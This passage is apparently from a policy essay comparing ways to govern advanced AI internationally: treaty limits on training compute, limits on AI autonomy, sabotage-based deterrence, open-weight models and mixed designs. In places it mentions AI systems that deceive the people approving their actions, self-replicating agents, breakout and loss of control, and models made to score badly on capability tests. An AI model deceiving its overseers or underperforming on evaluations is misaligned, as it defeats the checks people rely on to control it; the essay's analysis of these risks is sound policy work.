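| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only listed methods |
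| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |
| Owning chips equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s | Only in monitored facilities |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the leading edge in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the proposed maximum. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach that maximum.

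The draft also bans some research, because better methods get more capability from the same computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the treaty's limit would in two years be as capable as one using nine times as much computing power today, so a treaty that capped only computing power would steadily lose its effect.

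Scher and colleagues also give a reason to doubt autonomy limits, although they do not use that term. Once developers have trained a system that can cause a catastrophe when run, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new systems. Scher and colleagues expect controls on use to be more invasive than controls on training. An autonomy limit is a control on use, and it lets developers keep training the systems that make such controls necessary.

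Their draft also has a breakout problem, because it leaves existing chips in place. By their figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the training maximum in under three hours. Nobody knows how much longer it would take to reach superintelligence, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country might get there before others could stop it. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more. They chose the more permissive version so that existing AI could still be used, and rely on inspection and enforcement to compensate for the shorter breakout time.

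The Statement on Superintelligence is much less detailed and has far more support. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The Future of Life Institute wrote the statement and launched it in October 2025 with signatories including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

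The Statement sets no threshold and doesn't say who would judge whether scientists and the public agree. It shows that people who disagree about almost everything else can support a limit on capability, but not that they would accept MIRI's version. Someone could sign it to stop anyone from building a machine far more capable than any person and still object to banning a successor to DeepSeek-V3.

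### The replies

A capability limit has greater drawbacks than an autonomy limit. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. People could keep using existing models, but they would lose most of the benefits better general-purpose models might have brought. Under an autonomy limit, a laboratory could build the better model and let it design a drug, provided a person approved the important steps.

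Whether that reply succeeds depends on how dangerous the better model is. If the main danger is a drone that attacks the wrong ship, the loss of most AI progress would far outweigh the benefit of preventing it. Scher and colleagues say many experts see a 10% chance that advanced AI kills everyone. If those experts are right, the forgone benefits look small. An approval rule is also a poor defence against a system that can deceive the person who approves its actions.

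The leading powers have so far refused to limit AI capability. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the heads of leading American AI companies were backing a coordinated slowdown for safety, but Donald Trump rejected it, mainly because of competition with China. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes the White House and its allies as "lonely" in insisting that AI must accelerate without government ground rules. Xi Jinping has called for human control of AI, which is a much weaker demand than a halt.

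On 2 October, shortly after the Washington summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had also turned down calls to cooperate with Beijing on safety. Seven weeks later, by Bessent's account, Trump and Xi agreed that people should be involved in major military actions. This is modest evidence that leaders find limits on autonomy easier to accept than limits on capability. It also shows that leaders can soften a refusal within weeks, so today's opposition to capability limits may not last either.

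Autonomy limits could help prepare a wider agreement. Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical route to their own treaty that begins with limits on use. In the first stage, Washington and Beijing would jointly renounce certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. They would then set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and announce large training runs in advance. They would start negotiating training limits only in the third stage. This scenario suggests that people who want to halt AI development could support an autonomy limit as a first step.

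The Partial Test Ban Treaty is a reason for caution, because it solved the problem of fallout but the arms race continued with underground tests. A successful autonomy limit might similarly prevent the most frightening accidents and so reduce the pressure for further restrictions. Delay would also make those restrictions harder to achieve if Scher and colleagues are right that each year a given level of capability becomes cheaper to reach and more chips spread around the world.

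### Deterrence by sabotage

A third position relies on threats instead of a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state will sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival dominate the world or lose control of its AI. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

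A state could begin by spying on its rival's AI project, then sabotage it secretly by corrupting its training data or making its chips fail more often. It could escalate to open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the building or threaten other targets. Each side would know that the other could do this, so neither would try for a monopoly.

Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of agreements to halt AI development once a test finds a dangerous ability, "such as hacking or autonomous operation". They argue that armies want exactly these abilities, and that without verification or the threat of force, each side would assume the other was continuing in secret. The same argument applies to autonomy limits on weapons, but it is weaker against a ban on self-replication, because fewer armies would want to break one.

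Sabotage works best against slow, visible projects. A rival can find a data centre that trains a model for months and has time to disrupt it. The rival has no comparable target when an army changes the software on thousands of scattered drones over two days. The threat of sabotage might therefore hold back the growth of capability, but it would do little to enforce an autonomy limit directly.

Critics doubt that the standoff would be stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that it may arise by default, but notes that each side would need to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if companies learn to protect their projects from hackers and spies, states would have only missile strikes left to threaten, which would be dangerously unstable.

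If attacks on AI training are secret, a government whose training run has failed by accident may also blame its rival and retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues regard it as an advantage that training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, because this helps hide an attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose ways to reduce these risks. States could make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, allow inspections and agree not to fortify their projects. These additions bring their position close to a treaty. MIRI's draft also resembles their position, because it permits cyberattacks and military strikes as a last resort against a country building superintelligence. The draft at least specifies which activities would justify an attack, whereas under mutual sabotage each government decides for itself what it cannot tolerate.

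### Models that anyone can download

Even if the United States and China fully complied with an autonomy limit, others could ignore it. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) explains that when a developer publishes a model's weights, other organisations can run the model on their own computers and modify it. They can also connect it to a program that approves every action automatically.

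Open-weight models are not far behind the best. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of the leading open-weight model on 3 December and calculated how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached it. The gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Companies may have reached the same scores sooner with private models, so the true gap could be longer.

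Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of about 4.4 months in the length of task a model can complete, the measure closest to the ability to act alone. An agreement between the two leading powers would therefore keep a given level of unsupervised ability from others for about three or four months after the first public release.

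Those other users would usually have fewer chips. Even Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. A criminal group might run a few unsupervised agents, but not the thousands that a state or a large company can run. A shortage of chips matters less for self-replication and cyberattacks, where one successful agent can spread or do great damage. A state could also have such a group break the limit on its behalf and deny involvement.

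Open weights are a problem for capability limits too. Scher and colleagues accept that states cannot stop people from using models that are already public, and would ban only large modifications to them. Removing an approval step needs no training, so that ban would not prevent it. But their agreement would at least stop downloadable models from getting much better, whereas under an autonomy limit alone, the systems that outsiders can run without supervision would improve every few months.

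States could agree to withhold the weights of the most capable models. This would restrict who has a capability without restricting how far developers can advance it. But Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against one. China would probably resist more strongly, because publishing weights lets Moonshot's models run on more computers than the company can afford. China would also give up more, because its best open-weight model is almost three months ahead of America's by Raschka's measure.

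### Mixed designs

States have several options between limiting autonomy alone and halting AI development, each of which combines an approval rule with some restriction on capability. The examples in the table are invented.

| Design | Example | Effect on breakout time | What it concedes to the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy rules that tighten with capability | An agent that can reliably finish a month's work alone may run only in a monitored data centre | Little or none | The same permission is more dangerous in a more capable system |
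| Approval built into hardware | A drone cannot fire without a signal from a separate console | Lengthens it, because the army has to replace parts | A promise about software gives too little warning |
| A capability trigger | Larger training runs stop once a model can copy itself across well-defended networks | Stops it from shrinking further | Autonomy limits are enough only up to a point |
| Shared off-switches | Each state can shut down the other's largest AI data centres | None, but speeds up the response | States need power over each other's capability |
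| Stages | An autonomy limit now, and training limits later | None at first | An autonomy limit is temporary |

Autonomy rules that tighten as capability grows sacrifice the fewest of AI's benefits, because developers could build whatever they liked and weak agents could work almost unsupervised. But states would have to agree on how to measure capability, and a company would have a reason to make its model score badly. The result could also depend on the scoring rules, as it did when METR had to choose how to count cheating. MIRI's draft includes a body that tests new models and revises the thresholds, and this approach could also work for autonomy rules. Even so, the strict rule would limit only what a system is allowed to do, so a state could drop it in days.

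Enforcing human approval through hardware would give rivals more time to respond to a breakout. If an army needed 60 days to replace the parts that enforce approval, a rival that took 30 days to detect the work and respond would have 30 days to spare. The drawback is that the army couldn't attack a new target while its communications were jammed, because approval couldn't get through.

A capability trigger lets states postpone the hard decision until the danger is closer, but it may trigger too late. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, so the first model to reach the trigger might already be well past it. States would therefore need to set the trigger far below the level they feared, and would have to make the hard decision earlier after all.

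Hendrycks and colleagues list joint off-switches among the ways to stabilise deterrence, and Scher and colleagues suggest them as a way to discourage countries from leaving a treaty. A switch could stop thousands of agents within minutes of a government's decision, but it could not recall a drone in flight. Governments would also be tempted to use the switch against each other at the start of a war, so each would have to trust its rival not to use it first.

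An advantage of stages is that neither side has to accept a capability limit at first. But some governments might sign an autonomy limit only because it leaves them free to build the most capable AI they can. If they expected training limits to follow, they would have a reason to refuse the first stage too.
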